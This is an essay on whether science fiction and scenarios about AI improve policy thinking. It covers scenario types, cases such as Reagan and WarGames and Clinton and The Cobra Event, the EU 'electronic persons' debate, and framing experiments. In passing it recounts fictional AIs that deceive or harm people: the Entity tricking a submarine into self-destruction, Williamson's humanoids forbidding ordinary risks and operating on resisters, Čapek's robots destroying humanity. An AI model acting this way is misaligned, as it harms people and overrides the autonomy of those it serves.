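# Do science fiction and speculative scenarios about AI-driven societies improve present-day policy thinking?

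## What counts as an imagined future, and what would count as improvement?

An imagined future is a description of events that have not happened, or of a society that does not exist, made for other people to think about. Governments have planned with such descriptions for two centuries. Prussian officers devised the modern war game in the 1820s, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). Agencies in the United States and France began using scenarios in the 1950s to plan decisions whose effects would last decades, and companies took notice when the oil firm Shell, an early user, responded well to the 1973 oil crisis (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*). Novelists including Isaac Asimov, Ray Bradbury and Arthur C. Clarke also joined futures sessions and military scenario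 workshops at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, according to *What fiction does within and outside technoscience* (Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert, 2026).

Many of these works describe societies that artificial intelligence (AI) has reshaped. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", shows artificial workers who take over human labour and then destroy humanity. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms and depend for everything on a worldwide machine that they no longer know how to repair. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, begun in 1987, portray a rich, moneyless civilisation run by vastly superhuman "Minds". The AI Futures Project's policy scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes decisive action by the American and Chinese governments that delays superintelligence (AI far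 more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

People who disagree about whether such works help policymakers often mean different things by "scenario", and different things again by "help".

### Kinds of imagined future

A scenario describes a course of events or a state of the world for people to think through, with or without a claim that it is likely. A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, in a form that someone can later score. Specialists disagree about whether the two can overlap. Börjeson and colleagues, in *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), sort scenarios by whether users want to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. They count predictions as scenarios because many practitioners do, but concede that early developers of the method, such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, would have objected. The broad usage is more convenient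 for AI because some of the best-known AI scenarios are partly forecasts.

Three questions do most of the work of telling the kinds apart.

| Kind | Do its makers call it likely? | Can anyone score it later? | Who decides what happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | Rarely | Not in any agreed way | The author |
| Exploratory scenario | No, only plausible | No, since it carries no probability | A team, usually with invited experts |
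| Scenario forecast | Yes, or at least likelier than rival stories | Yes, where it gives dates and numbers | Forecasters, within their evidence |
| Normative scenario | No, but desirable and achievable | Not as a prediction | Advocates, working towards a goal |
| War game | No | No | Players, an umpire and chance |
| Philosophical thought experiment | No, and it may be impossible | No | The philosopher sets it up and the reader judges |

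Forster's story shows why fiction is hard to score. His characters talk through glowing plates that carry sound and moving pictures, which may remind a modern reader of video calls. But Forster gave no date and no measure of success, so one reader can call the story remarkably prescient while another can object that people don't live in underground cells, as his characters do.

Exploratory scenario reports avoid the problem by describing several contrasting futures without assigning them probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, does this with five futures.

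A scenario forecast is bolder because it tries to describe the most likely future. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a best guess at how superhuman AI would arrive, made concrete so that others could check it years later. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that the story was one of many possible futures, and the one that seemed most likely to the team. But the most likely of a hundred detailed stories may still have only a few chances in a hundred of coming true from start to finish, so it is fairer to score the dated claims one by one.

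Scoring also needs exact wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Other methods now point to much earlier dates, but these two answers are 69 years apart. A story that says only that AI is "taking over work" could therefore be right by one standard and wrong by the other for decades.

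The AI Futures Project also produced *AI 2027*, but it presents *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Arguing that governments probably will not follow the plan therefore does not refute it, but showing that no government could follow it would weaken the group's case, because the group says the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

In a war game, the writer gives up control of the plot. The Ministry of Defence defines it as a scenario-based model of warfare in which the players' decisions affect events and events affect the players' decisions. An umpire usually decides the results, and dice or a computer often add chance. The same opening can therefore lead to very different endings. A game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, and the Ministry warns that people may draw false lessons from a single run. Civilians play related games about AI, and Kokotajlo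 and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when they wrote their scenario.

Philosophers use imagined cases for another purpose. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked readers whether they would plug in for life to a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. He wanted to find out whether people care about anything besides how their lives feel from the inside, so it doesn't matter whether anyone will ever build the machine. A few works don't fit neatly into any of these categories. The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) uses ordinary economics to work out the consequences of a premise familiar to philosophers, that minds can be copied.

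An image can also change category as people use it in new ways. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert trace the gesture-controlled display in the film *Minority Report*. Cinema audiences know it is fictional. Engineers then cite it to explain what they want to build, and once it appears in a research roadmap, it helps direct work and money. So it makes sense to ask the three questions about each use of an imagined future as well as about the original text.

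### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred

Futures researchers have standard terms for how seriously to take a future. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) defines them. A possible future might happen, perhaps with knowledge that nobody has yet; Voros's example is the warp drive. A plausible future could happen given how people currently understand physics and society. A probable future is likely to happen, usually because present trends lead there. Probable futures are a subset of plausible ones, which are a subset of possible ones. A preferred future is one that somebody thinks ought to happen, and it can fall into any of these categories.

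Voros added another class, the preposterous, because some people would not even discuss certain ideas. He stresses that all these labels are judgements people make in the present, and that they change. The Moon landing passed through most of the classes, from preposterous to expected, before it happened. An adviser who calls a scenario implausible is therefore describing current knowledge as well as the world, and knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly.

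### Risk and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, people know the odds. A life insurer, for example, can predict fairly precisely how many customers will die this year, though not which ones. Deep uncertainty means that people don't know the odds or can't even list the possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* extends the term to cases where experts or the people affected cannot agree on how a system works, on the probabilities, or on how to value the results. By that definition, a ministry could face deep uncertainty about automation even if every economist predicted the same number of lost jobs, because people would still disagree about how bad it is to be out of work.

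The Government Office for Science holds that more data and calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty, which is a little too strong, since evidence does build up. Sarma and colleagues think that some quantities, such as trends in the computing power available for AI, are already informative about the near term. They also find that the field lacks forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose outcomes are known. AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Without such forecasts, nobody can say how far to trust a given forecaster on AGI. AI policy thus involves both known and unknown odds. A forecast is the natural tool when planners know the odds, but otherwise they more often run a stress test, which means asking how a policy would perform in each of several different futures.

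### Four meanings of "improve"

The claim that imagined futures improve policy thinking may mean that they help people form more accurate beliefs, consider a wider range of outcomes and options, make better decisions, or clarify their values. One of these improvements can happen without the others. For example, a novel might leave a minister with well-considered views on surveillance but a worse estimate of when the technology will arrive, and an accurate forecast might improve people's beliefs without changing any decision.

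A researcher can test whether an imagined future makes people's beliefs more accurate by scoring their predictions, made with and without it, against what later happens. For advanced AI, this could take a long time. Beliefs about how things work are quicker to check. In 1905, Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month war game about a war between Germany and France in which Britain sent an army across the Channel. The Admiralty had envisaged 42 ships and a seven-day crossing. According to the Ministry of Defence, only 22 ships were operating by the tenth day of the game, and the whole movement took 34 days. Officials could check those figures against the ships actually available without waiting for a war.

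An experimenter can measure range by counting the outcomes and options that people mention before and after working with a scenario, or by measuring the margins they put around their estimates. Two early experiments reviewed by Phadnis and colleagues reached conflicting results. In a 1993 study by Paul Schoemaker, business students set wider margins after working with scenarios. In a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology undergraduates who had used scenarios were more confident in their fifty-year estimates than students who had not. Only the 1996 study had a comparison group, and the business students knew more about their questions, so either difference might explain the disagreement. A wider range is not always better, because an official who rules nothing out will avoid surprise but will not know what to prepare for.

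Better decisions are the hardest of the four to demonstrate, because luck can make a sound decision turn out badly or a poor one turn out well. Phadnis and colleagues argue that outcomes can't show whether scenario planning works, because too many other factors affect them. For example, the Ministry of Defence partly credits Grierson's game with British troops being in the right place in 1914, but we can't know where they would have been without it. Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. One study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but that might only be because strong companies are more likely to use it.

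An alternative is to track how people's judgements change. Phadnis and colleagues did this at three workshops that American transport agencies held to help choose investments for the next thirty years. Experts judged the investments beforehand, again after studying one scenario in depth, and a final time after seeing how the investments fared in every scenario. After the single scenario, experts tended to think better of an investment if it had proved useful there and worse of it if it had not. By the end, 55 per cent of the judgements at one workshop and almost 70 per cent at another had changed, but overall confidence had neither risen nor fallen. The experts also came to prefer more flexible investments.

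These were experienced people with real projects at stake, so the effects deserve to be taken seriously. But the workshops can't establish whether the new judgements were better. They had no comparison group, and the experts' opinions followed whichever scenario they happened to receive, which is a reason for doubt. A stronger test would randomly assign planners to receive either scenarios or an equally long ordinary briefing, then try out both groups' choices in simulated futures. The experimenters could then measure regret, which is the gap, in a given future, between the result of the policy chosen and the result of the best policy for that future.

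Two people can accept the same forecast and still choose differently because they hold different values. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation in different ways. Much scenario work addresses values and makes little attempt at prediction. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 computing papers and found five main aims: to gather people's needs and values, to help marginalised groups imagine technological futures, to provoke ethical reflection, to anticipate threats, and to explore how people see new technologies before launch. Such work would improve policy thinking if it helped people say what they would give up for what, and tell whether they disagree about facts or priorities. A change of opinion would not be enough. Barnett and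 colleagues stress that scenarios are never neutral, and a reader who adopts the author's preferences may have been persuaded without becoming any clearer about the trade-offs. Researchers could test for this by giving opposing scenarios to different groups and checking whether both can then describe the same trade-off.

### Three positions

Opinion on this question falls into three broad camps. The first holds that imagined futures are informative. Kokotajlo and colleagues, for example, say that describing a whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed. The second holds that such work misleads, because a vivid, detailed story feels more likely than it is and draws attention away from duller possibilities. The third holds that an imagined future mainly reveals its authors' hopes and fears and the arguments of their own day. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert similarly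 describe science fiction as a way of reflecting on the present through invented futures.

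## Have stories about AI moved policymakers and the public?

A story can help or harm policy only if it reaches policymakers or the voters they answer to. A politician's mention of a film is weak evidence of influence, because politicians like to mention films their listeners have seen. A convincing case needs evidence that an official encountered the story before the policy changed, that something then changed inside government, and that the change would not have happened anyway. Evidence for the last point is nearly always missing, because researchers can't observe what the same government would have done without the story. Experiments on the public can provide it, since researchers can randomly assign who sees the story, but the participants don't make policy.

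### Ronald Reagan and WarGames

The best-documented case is *WarGames* (1983), a film in which a teenage hacker unwittingly breaks into the computer of NORAD, the North American air defence command. An AI on the computer that plays war games then nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructed what followed from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday he met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union, and retold the plot in detail. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse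 than you think". Fifteen months later, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of telecommunications and computers.

Reagan almost certainly asked his question because of the film, but it is harder to say how much of the directive followed from the question. According to a memo from 7 September 1983, filed with an early draft in the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, supplied the draft. The memo's author remarked that including computers significantly changed the scope of the old policy, and that the NSA's proposed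 role was controversial. Neither the memo nor the draft mentions *WarGames*.

These papers fit Kaplan's account, since the work began after Reagan's question and extended an old policy to the machines he had asked about. They also fit a more routine explanation, that officials were updating a six-year-old directive because telephone and computer networks were merging. A later version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, gives that reason, along with the threat from foreign intelligence services. Congress had its own interest in the subject. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on a computer crime bill in September 1982, more than eight months before the film came out. In 1985 testimony about the directive, GAO, the audit office of Congress, cited a separate House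 report on computer security from April 1984. The film probably explains why a president became interested in computer security in June 1983, and it may well have sped up the work, but specialists who already knew the subject decided what the directive would contain.

Some of those specialists had also shaped the film, so Reagan learned from it what his own government's advisers had known for sixteen years. Willis Ware, who headed the computer science department at RAND, had written in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network that many people used from unprotected places, but his warnings had little effect in government. In the early 1980s the screenwriters of *WarGames*, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked him whether their plot was believable, because they assumed that the military kept its computers off the public telephone lines. Ware, who had helped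 design the software for the real NORAD computer, told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a port open, so anyone who dialled the right number could get in. Ware was also a long-standing friend of Donald Latham, the Pentagon official whom Vessey asked to answer the president's question. Latham had another reason to take the question seriously, because he knew that the NSA had been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems for years and that others could do the same to the United States.

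The film's inventions did little harm because Reagan turned the plot into a question that specialists could check. They confirmed that the break-in was possible. The directive deals with interception and unauthorised access, and nothing in it reflects the film's AI, which nearly starts a war by itself. So the standard example of an AI film that changed policy is better described as a film about hacking. The directive ran into trouble for reasons unrelated to the script. Kaplan says that it put the NSA in charge of securing private computers as well as government ones, although the surviving drafts refer only to encouraging companies to protect themselves. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who cared about civil liberties, objected to giving a spy agency a domestic role and got a law passed that overrode the directive.

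Members of Congress watched clips of *WarGames* at hearings on the anti-hacking legislation that later grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). Electronic Book Review cites the media scholar Stephanie Schulte, who found that every major American news organisation asked officials whether the "WarGames Scenario" could happen. The legislative effort began before the film, as the 1982 hearing shows, but the film gave legislators a way to explain the problem to people who had never used a modem.

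Reagan announced his plan for a shield against nuclear missiles in March 1983, three months before he saw *WarGames*. The novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle had led a citizens' council on space policy, and New America reports that Reagan took language for his speech directly from its papers, after consulting few or none of his own experts. A White House technical adviser later recalled being "stunned". The government spent billions of dollars on the plan and got little that could stop a missile. Niven and Pournelle influenced Reagan as advisers, through reports written with aerospace professionals, so this is not quite a case of a story moving a president. But it suggests that *WarGames* worked out better because Reagan asked experts about the film's premise before acting on it, which he didn't do with the missile shield.

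### Bill Clinton and The Cobra Event

Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event* (1997) has no AI in it, but it is the clearest example of a novel with a false premise reaching a president. In the novel, a deranged scientist engineers a virus that combines features of smallpox, the common cold and an insect virus, then tests it on people in New York. At a private gathering in 1997, a molecular biologist urged President Bill Clinton to read the novel, according to Crowley's review of *Germs*, a history of biological weapons.

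Clinton's response to the novel is well documented. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in Time, wrote that he met scientists and cabinet members in April 1998 "as a result of having read" it. The scientists impressed him so much that he asked them to brief senior defence and health officials. In October 1998 he signed a budget that gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about $51 million to stockpile medicines and vaccines for civilians, the origin of today's Strategic National Stockpile. Some officials in Washington told reporters that the White House's speed had surprised them. The health secretary, Donna Shalala, opened an article on the government's preparations with a reference to the novel.

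In the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), Clinton named *The Cobra Event* as one of several influences and said that Preston's sources had seemed credible to him. He also listed the bombings of the World Trade Center, Oklahoma City and two American embassies, the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, the size of the old Soviet weapons programmes, and conversations with scientists who were mapping the human genome. His national security adviser, Sandy Berger, had teased him for raising the subject six years earlier, when nobody else in the White House was thinking about it. The novel appeared several years after that, so it can't have created Clinton's concern with terrorism, but it very likely caused a particular meeting, which helped to start a programme. With so many real attacks in the news, some version of the programme would probably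 have started without the book.

Preston's virus was biologically absurd. "No way in hell it would work," C. J. Peters, a leading expert on dangerous viruses, says in MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998), and the molecular biologist Norton Zinder gave it "no probability of working". But the mistake hardly affected what the government bought. The administration wanted money for antibiotics, vaccine research and the training of local authorities. Antibiotics do nothing against viruses, so officials were clearly also preparing for anthrax and other bacteria. Such a stockpile is useful whether or not anyone can build a virus like Cobra.

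A vivid novel can also mislead people about how likely or how large a danger is, and the critics had a better case on this point. MIT Technology Review pointed out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had attempted at least nine biological attacks in the early 1990s and failed every time. Tuberculosis killed about 3 million people in 1997 and malaria perhaps 2.7 million, while Ebola killed about 25 in a typical year. The magazine argued that the $300 million the administration had requested should go to vaccines for common diseases instead. Two years later, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) criticised the alarm that had spread since the novel came out, including the defence secretary's insistence that an attack was a matter of when, not if.

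Clinton had been more careful than his defence secretary. He said in the 1999 interview that Americans "probably shouldn't be too worried" about an attack very soon, but that some group would very probably attempt or threaten one within a few years. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The attack bore out his forecast, though it looked nothing like the epidemic in the novel. The novel's false biology did not spoil the policy. Its horror may have made the policy too big, but nobody knows what Clinton would have spent if he had read only the briefings.

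### The European Parliament and "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on who should pay when a robot causes harm. Its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), opens with references to Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. A footnote lists Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules under which a robot may not injure a human being, must obey orders and must protect itself. In the most disputed passage, members asked the Commission to consider, among other options, whether the most advanced robots might in the long run become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they cause.

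Euronews (2018) reported in April that more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed an open letter against the idea, calling it "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". By June the letter had 257 signatories, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), run by legal scholars at Utrecht University. The signatories argued that the Parliament had overrated what even the most advanced robots could do. They blamed sensational press reports and a perception of robots "distorted by science fiction", and The Irish Times headlined its article *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They also feared that manufacturers would escape responsibility, and that a legal status modelled on that of human beings would give robots rights that conflicted with human rights.

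The references to science fiction show that the drafters knew the stories and expected their readers to know them, but not that the stories produced the proposal. Members corrected Asimov in the resolution, writing that his laws must apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. The argument for a new legal status is an ordinary legal one. Existing law makes a person liable when someone can trace the harm to that person's act or omission. If a robot learns from its own experience and then does something nobody could have foreseen, a victim might have no one to sue. Lawyers solved a somewhat similar problem long ago by treating companies as legal persons, and a legislator who had never read science fiction could have borrowed that solution.

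Fiction may still have made the solution seem more natural than it was. The resolution describes robots that "can take autonomous decisions", and readers who grew up with robot characters may picture something much closer to a colleague than to the machines of 2017. But this is a guess about what the drafters thought. No one has published interviews or early drafts that would settle it, and the causal evidence is much weaker than for Reagan or Clinton.

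The critics sometimes made the proposal sound bolder than it was. Electronic personhood was the last of six options, after compulsory insurance and several kinds of compensation fund. In the same resolution, members stated that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". Parliament soon dropped the idea. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted by 626 votes to 25, backed rules under which victims could claim against the operators of AI systems. A draft of its key paragraph, in Parltrack's *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)*, says that giving AI systems legal personality is unnecessary because any harm they do results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them, and the adopted text kept that reasoning.

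Later EU law also left out electronic personhood. The AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the companies and public bodies that provide or use AI systems. A new product liability directive, also from 2024, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects. A separate AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, did not include electronic persons either. If science fiction did put a bad idea into the 2017 resolution, ordinary consultation and redrafting kept it out of later law, though this took a few years of argument.

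### Joe Biden and JD Vance

Two more recent cases involve stories about AI itself, but the evidence that they had influence is weaker. In 2023 President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which tricks a submarine into destroying itself. That October Biden signed an executive order that, among many other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards.

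Reed's remark is conditional, and the dates suggest that the film did not prompt the order, although reporters often say it did. Biden met AI experts in San Francisco in June 2023, and the film opened in July. On 21 July, when seven companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House, the administration announced that it was already developing an executive order. Reed also said that Biden had seen AI-made fake images of himself and had learned how software can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. These real products matched parts of the order, such as its work on labelling AI-generated content, far better than the Entity did. The film may have strengthened a concern that Biden already had, but nobody has identified a clause that it added. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

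Vice-President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read a detailed AI scenario. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, published the month before. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it looked dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue its own development during an American pause and end up dominant.

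This is firm evidence of readership, which scenario writers seldom get, but it doesn't show that the reading changed anything. Vance had told a summit in Paris that February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and his answer to Douthat expressed the same worry about losing a race. A reader can accept a scenario's picture of two superpowers racing and conclude that slowing down is too risky, although members of the *AI 2027* team later published a plan for slowing down. To show influence, a researcher would need something like Reagan's question to Vessey, such as a request to officials, a meeting or a changed draft that followed from the reading, and no such record is public.

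### The campaign against "killer robots"

Campaigners for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, call them "killer robots". Newspapers often illustrate articles about them with the machines from the *Terminator* films. Supporters of the weapons complain that this frightens the public with Hollywood monsters. Both sides assume that the films affect how people see the weapons.

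The political scientist Charli Carpenter noticed that scholars often asserted a link between science fiction and politics but rarely looked for it in the field. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter 2016), she interviewed leading figures in the campaign against killer robots and observed its main events. Campaigners did draw on popular culture. Her sources include two 2014 pieces by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Interviews and observation can show how activists use stories and what they think the stories do for them, but not whether the audience would have felt differently without the stories.

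Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young therefore ran a survey experiment, which they described on the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons, and varied whether the question used the phrase "killer robots". They also gave everyone a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards.

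Overall, neither calling the weapons "killer robots" nor reminding people of the films made a significant difference to how much people opposed them. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more than others did, and still more if the researchers had reminded them of the films first. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter concluded that the public's opposition comes more from the weapons themselves than from the campaign's wording.

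The result is good evidence against the claim that a scary label creates opposition, but weaker evidence that films have no influence. Young and Carpenter assigned the label and the reminder at random, but they could not assign how much people had watched over their lives. Heavy viewers may differ from other people in age, politics or interest in technology, and any of these might explain their opposition. The finding about heavy viewers also rests on a small part of the sample. The experiment could also understate the influence of films, because nearly every American adult already knows something of the *Terminator* story and a reminder adds little. If the films changed attitudes across the country decades ago, this kind of experiment would miss the change, because no unexposed group remains for comparison. Asking people to explain their views would not reveal it either, since few people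 remember where they picked up a fear.

### Dystopias and political violence

Randomly choosing who gets a story avoids the problem of past viewing. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three such experiments with dystopian fiction, using *The Hunger Games* and *Divergent*, in which young heroes rebel against cruel governments. People who had just been exposed to a dystopian story were more willing to say that radical political action, especially violent action, can be justified. In the first experiment, the difference was about eight percentage points. Jones and Paris found no sign that the stories made people cynical about politics or doubtful that they could change anything, although many commentators expect these effects.

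They also tested whether on-screen violence alone explained this. A violent action film without a dystopian setting didn't have the same effect, and neither did news footage of police cracking down on protesters. Apparently the framing mattered, because in these stories the government is plainly evil and the rebels are plainly right, which is rarely the case in news reports.

The experiments show that fiction can shift political attitudes in a direction that critics hadn't predicted. But they concern what people say shortly after exposure, and believing that rebellion is sometimes justified doesn't mean someone will rebel. The stories are also about tyranny rather than AI. An AI story with a wicked corporation and a brave resistance might have the same effect, but a story like "The Machine Stops", where everyone has willingly given in to the system, might not. Young and Carpenter found no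 overall effect where Jones and Paris found one. The difference in method probably explains much of this, since recalling the title of a film you saw years ago is a much weaker experience than following a rebellion scene by scene.

### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

Many critics of AI catastrophe stories worry mainly that the thought of machines exterminating humanity will distract people from biased hiring software, fraud and surveillance. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is reasonable, because attention is limited and extinction can easily crowd out other subjects.

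*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of harm today, or as a benefit, then rated how much various dangers concerned them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which concerned participants much more than extinction regardless of which headlines they read. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, so they could not pick a convenient result afterwards, and they had enough participants to detect a sizeable fall in concern about present harms.

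Reading a few headlines is a mild treatment, however, and we may not learn much from it about the effects of years of films and news coverage. A detailed scenario that takes an afternoon to read might also have a stronger effect. In addition, people filling in a questionnaire can rate every danger as very serious, but crowding out happens when they have to choose, for example, which charity to support or which question to put to a candidate. An experiment that gave participants a fixed budget to divide among several AI dangers would test the critics' worry more directly.

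*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI might mobilise 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. This is consistent with the earlier result, because frightening headlines can slightly raise concern about extinction without making it the issue that gets people to a meeting or a protest. The study compares messages with one another, so it can't show whether hearing about extinction makes someone less willing to act on jobs, and people who say they would act may not. Still, if extinction is the least mobilising theme, it is unlikely to push the others out of public debate.

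None of this shows how officials divide their attention. A member of the public can worry about two things at once, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose a topic, and a ministry with ten AI specialists has to decide what they work on. Officials also hear from lobbyists, researchers and advisers whom most voters never meet, so distant dangers could displace present ones on a ministry's agenda without changing public opinion. But a minister who becomes interested in AI because of a film may also go on to ask about fraud and bias, much as Reagan's question about a teenage hacker led to work on foreign espionage.

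Researchers could study this by counting the hearings, staff and money devoted to each kind of danger before and after a prominent story appears, and by comparing governments where the story had larger and smaller audiences. The argument over *The Cobra Event* comes closest to that approach, because the critics complained about an actual budget. But they compared spending on biological defence with deaths from malaria and tuberculosis. To prove that the novel had diverted money from those diseases, they would have had to show that Congress would otherwise have spent the money on them.

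## How can an invented story teach anything true?

Reagan had to ask a general whether *WarGames* was realistic, since the screenwriters could give NORAD an open telephone line whether or not the real NORAD had one. Every invented story raises this difficulty. An experiment's result is evidence about the world because the scientist doesn't choose it, whereas an author chooses both what the characters do and what happens to them as a result.

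Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", which the American magazine Astounding Science Fiction printed in July 1947, makes a good test case because its premise is simple. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A rival firm opens, run by robots called humanoids, which offer their services free under a single Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They replace the town's police officers and bank tellers, and forbid anything that might hurt anyone. When Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid tells him that "driving is really much too dangerous for human beings". The humanoids perform brain surgery on people who resist, which makes them content. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, who invented the humanoids, tries to destroy their central brain but fails, and comes back from surgery happy. Underhill sits with folded hands because he has nothing else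 to do.

A story's ending doesn't show what its premises would really lead to, because writers can give similar premises very different endings. In Williamson's original story, protective machines imprison the people they protect. He soon wrote a longer version, *The Humanoids*, and at his editor's request gave it a new ending, in which people have psychic powers to use against the machines. Kirkus Reviews finds the novel more hopeful than the "chilling" original. Nobody had learned anything new about robots between the two versions. Isaac Asimov's robots also follow rules that Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* considers basically the same as those of Williamson's machines, yet most of Asimov's robots are loyal helpers.

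### The case against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. The phrase means drawing conclusions about the world from statements that people invented and selected for a story. Invented statements don't record observations, and because authors select whatever makes a good story, reading a thousand stories doesn't help the way a thousand case histories might.

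Yudkowsky set out the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), starting from the difference between entertaining people and forecasting. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that humanity may be much more likely to die out suddenly than to fight off an army of robots, but that sudden extinction wouldn't be much fun to watch.

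Yudkowsky thinks a deeper problem would remain even if a careful reader corrected for this taste for drama. A forecaster can divide belief among several outcomes or admit to not knowing, while a novelist has to pick one. He parodies a story written in probabilities, whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. In a normal story, the novelist settles hundreds of such questions, down to the colour of a character's earrings. People then refer to all these details by a short name, as if they were a single idea.

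He measures this in bits of information, where one bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If a future were one of 2^100 equally likely ones, it would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow the field to four, and two more to settle on one. So nearly all the evidence is needed to find out which futures deserve attention. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AI will shut us in capsules, as the machines do in *The Matrix*, has skipped that step.

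A famous film can also shape what people argue about. Films about robot armies lead people to ask who would win, and draw attention away from how many kinds of mind an AI might have or how much depends on the way people build the first ones. Yudkowsky also noticed people citing films as if they were historical precedents. Viewers clearly don't take the *Terminator* films for prophecy, since nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the films. But when he mentioned a very clever AI, people would reply that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

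Yudkowsky once made the mistake himself. When someone cited a weak character in a novel by Vernor Vinge as evidence about brain implants, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised he could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to any forecast. Williamson's reasons for writing his story as he did were partly personal. In 1991 he traced its emotional force to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long.

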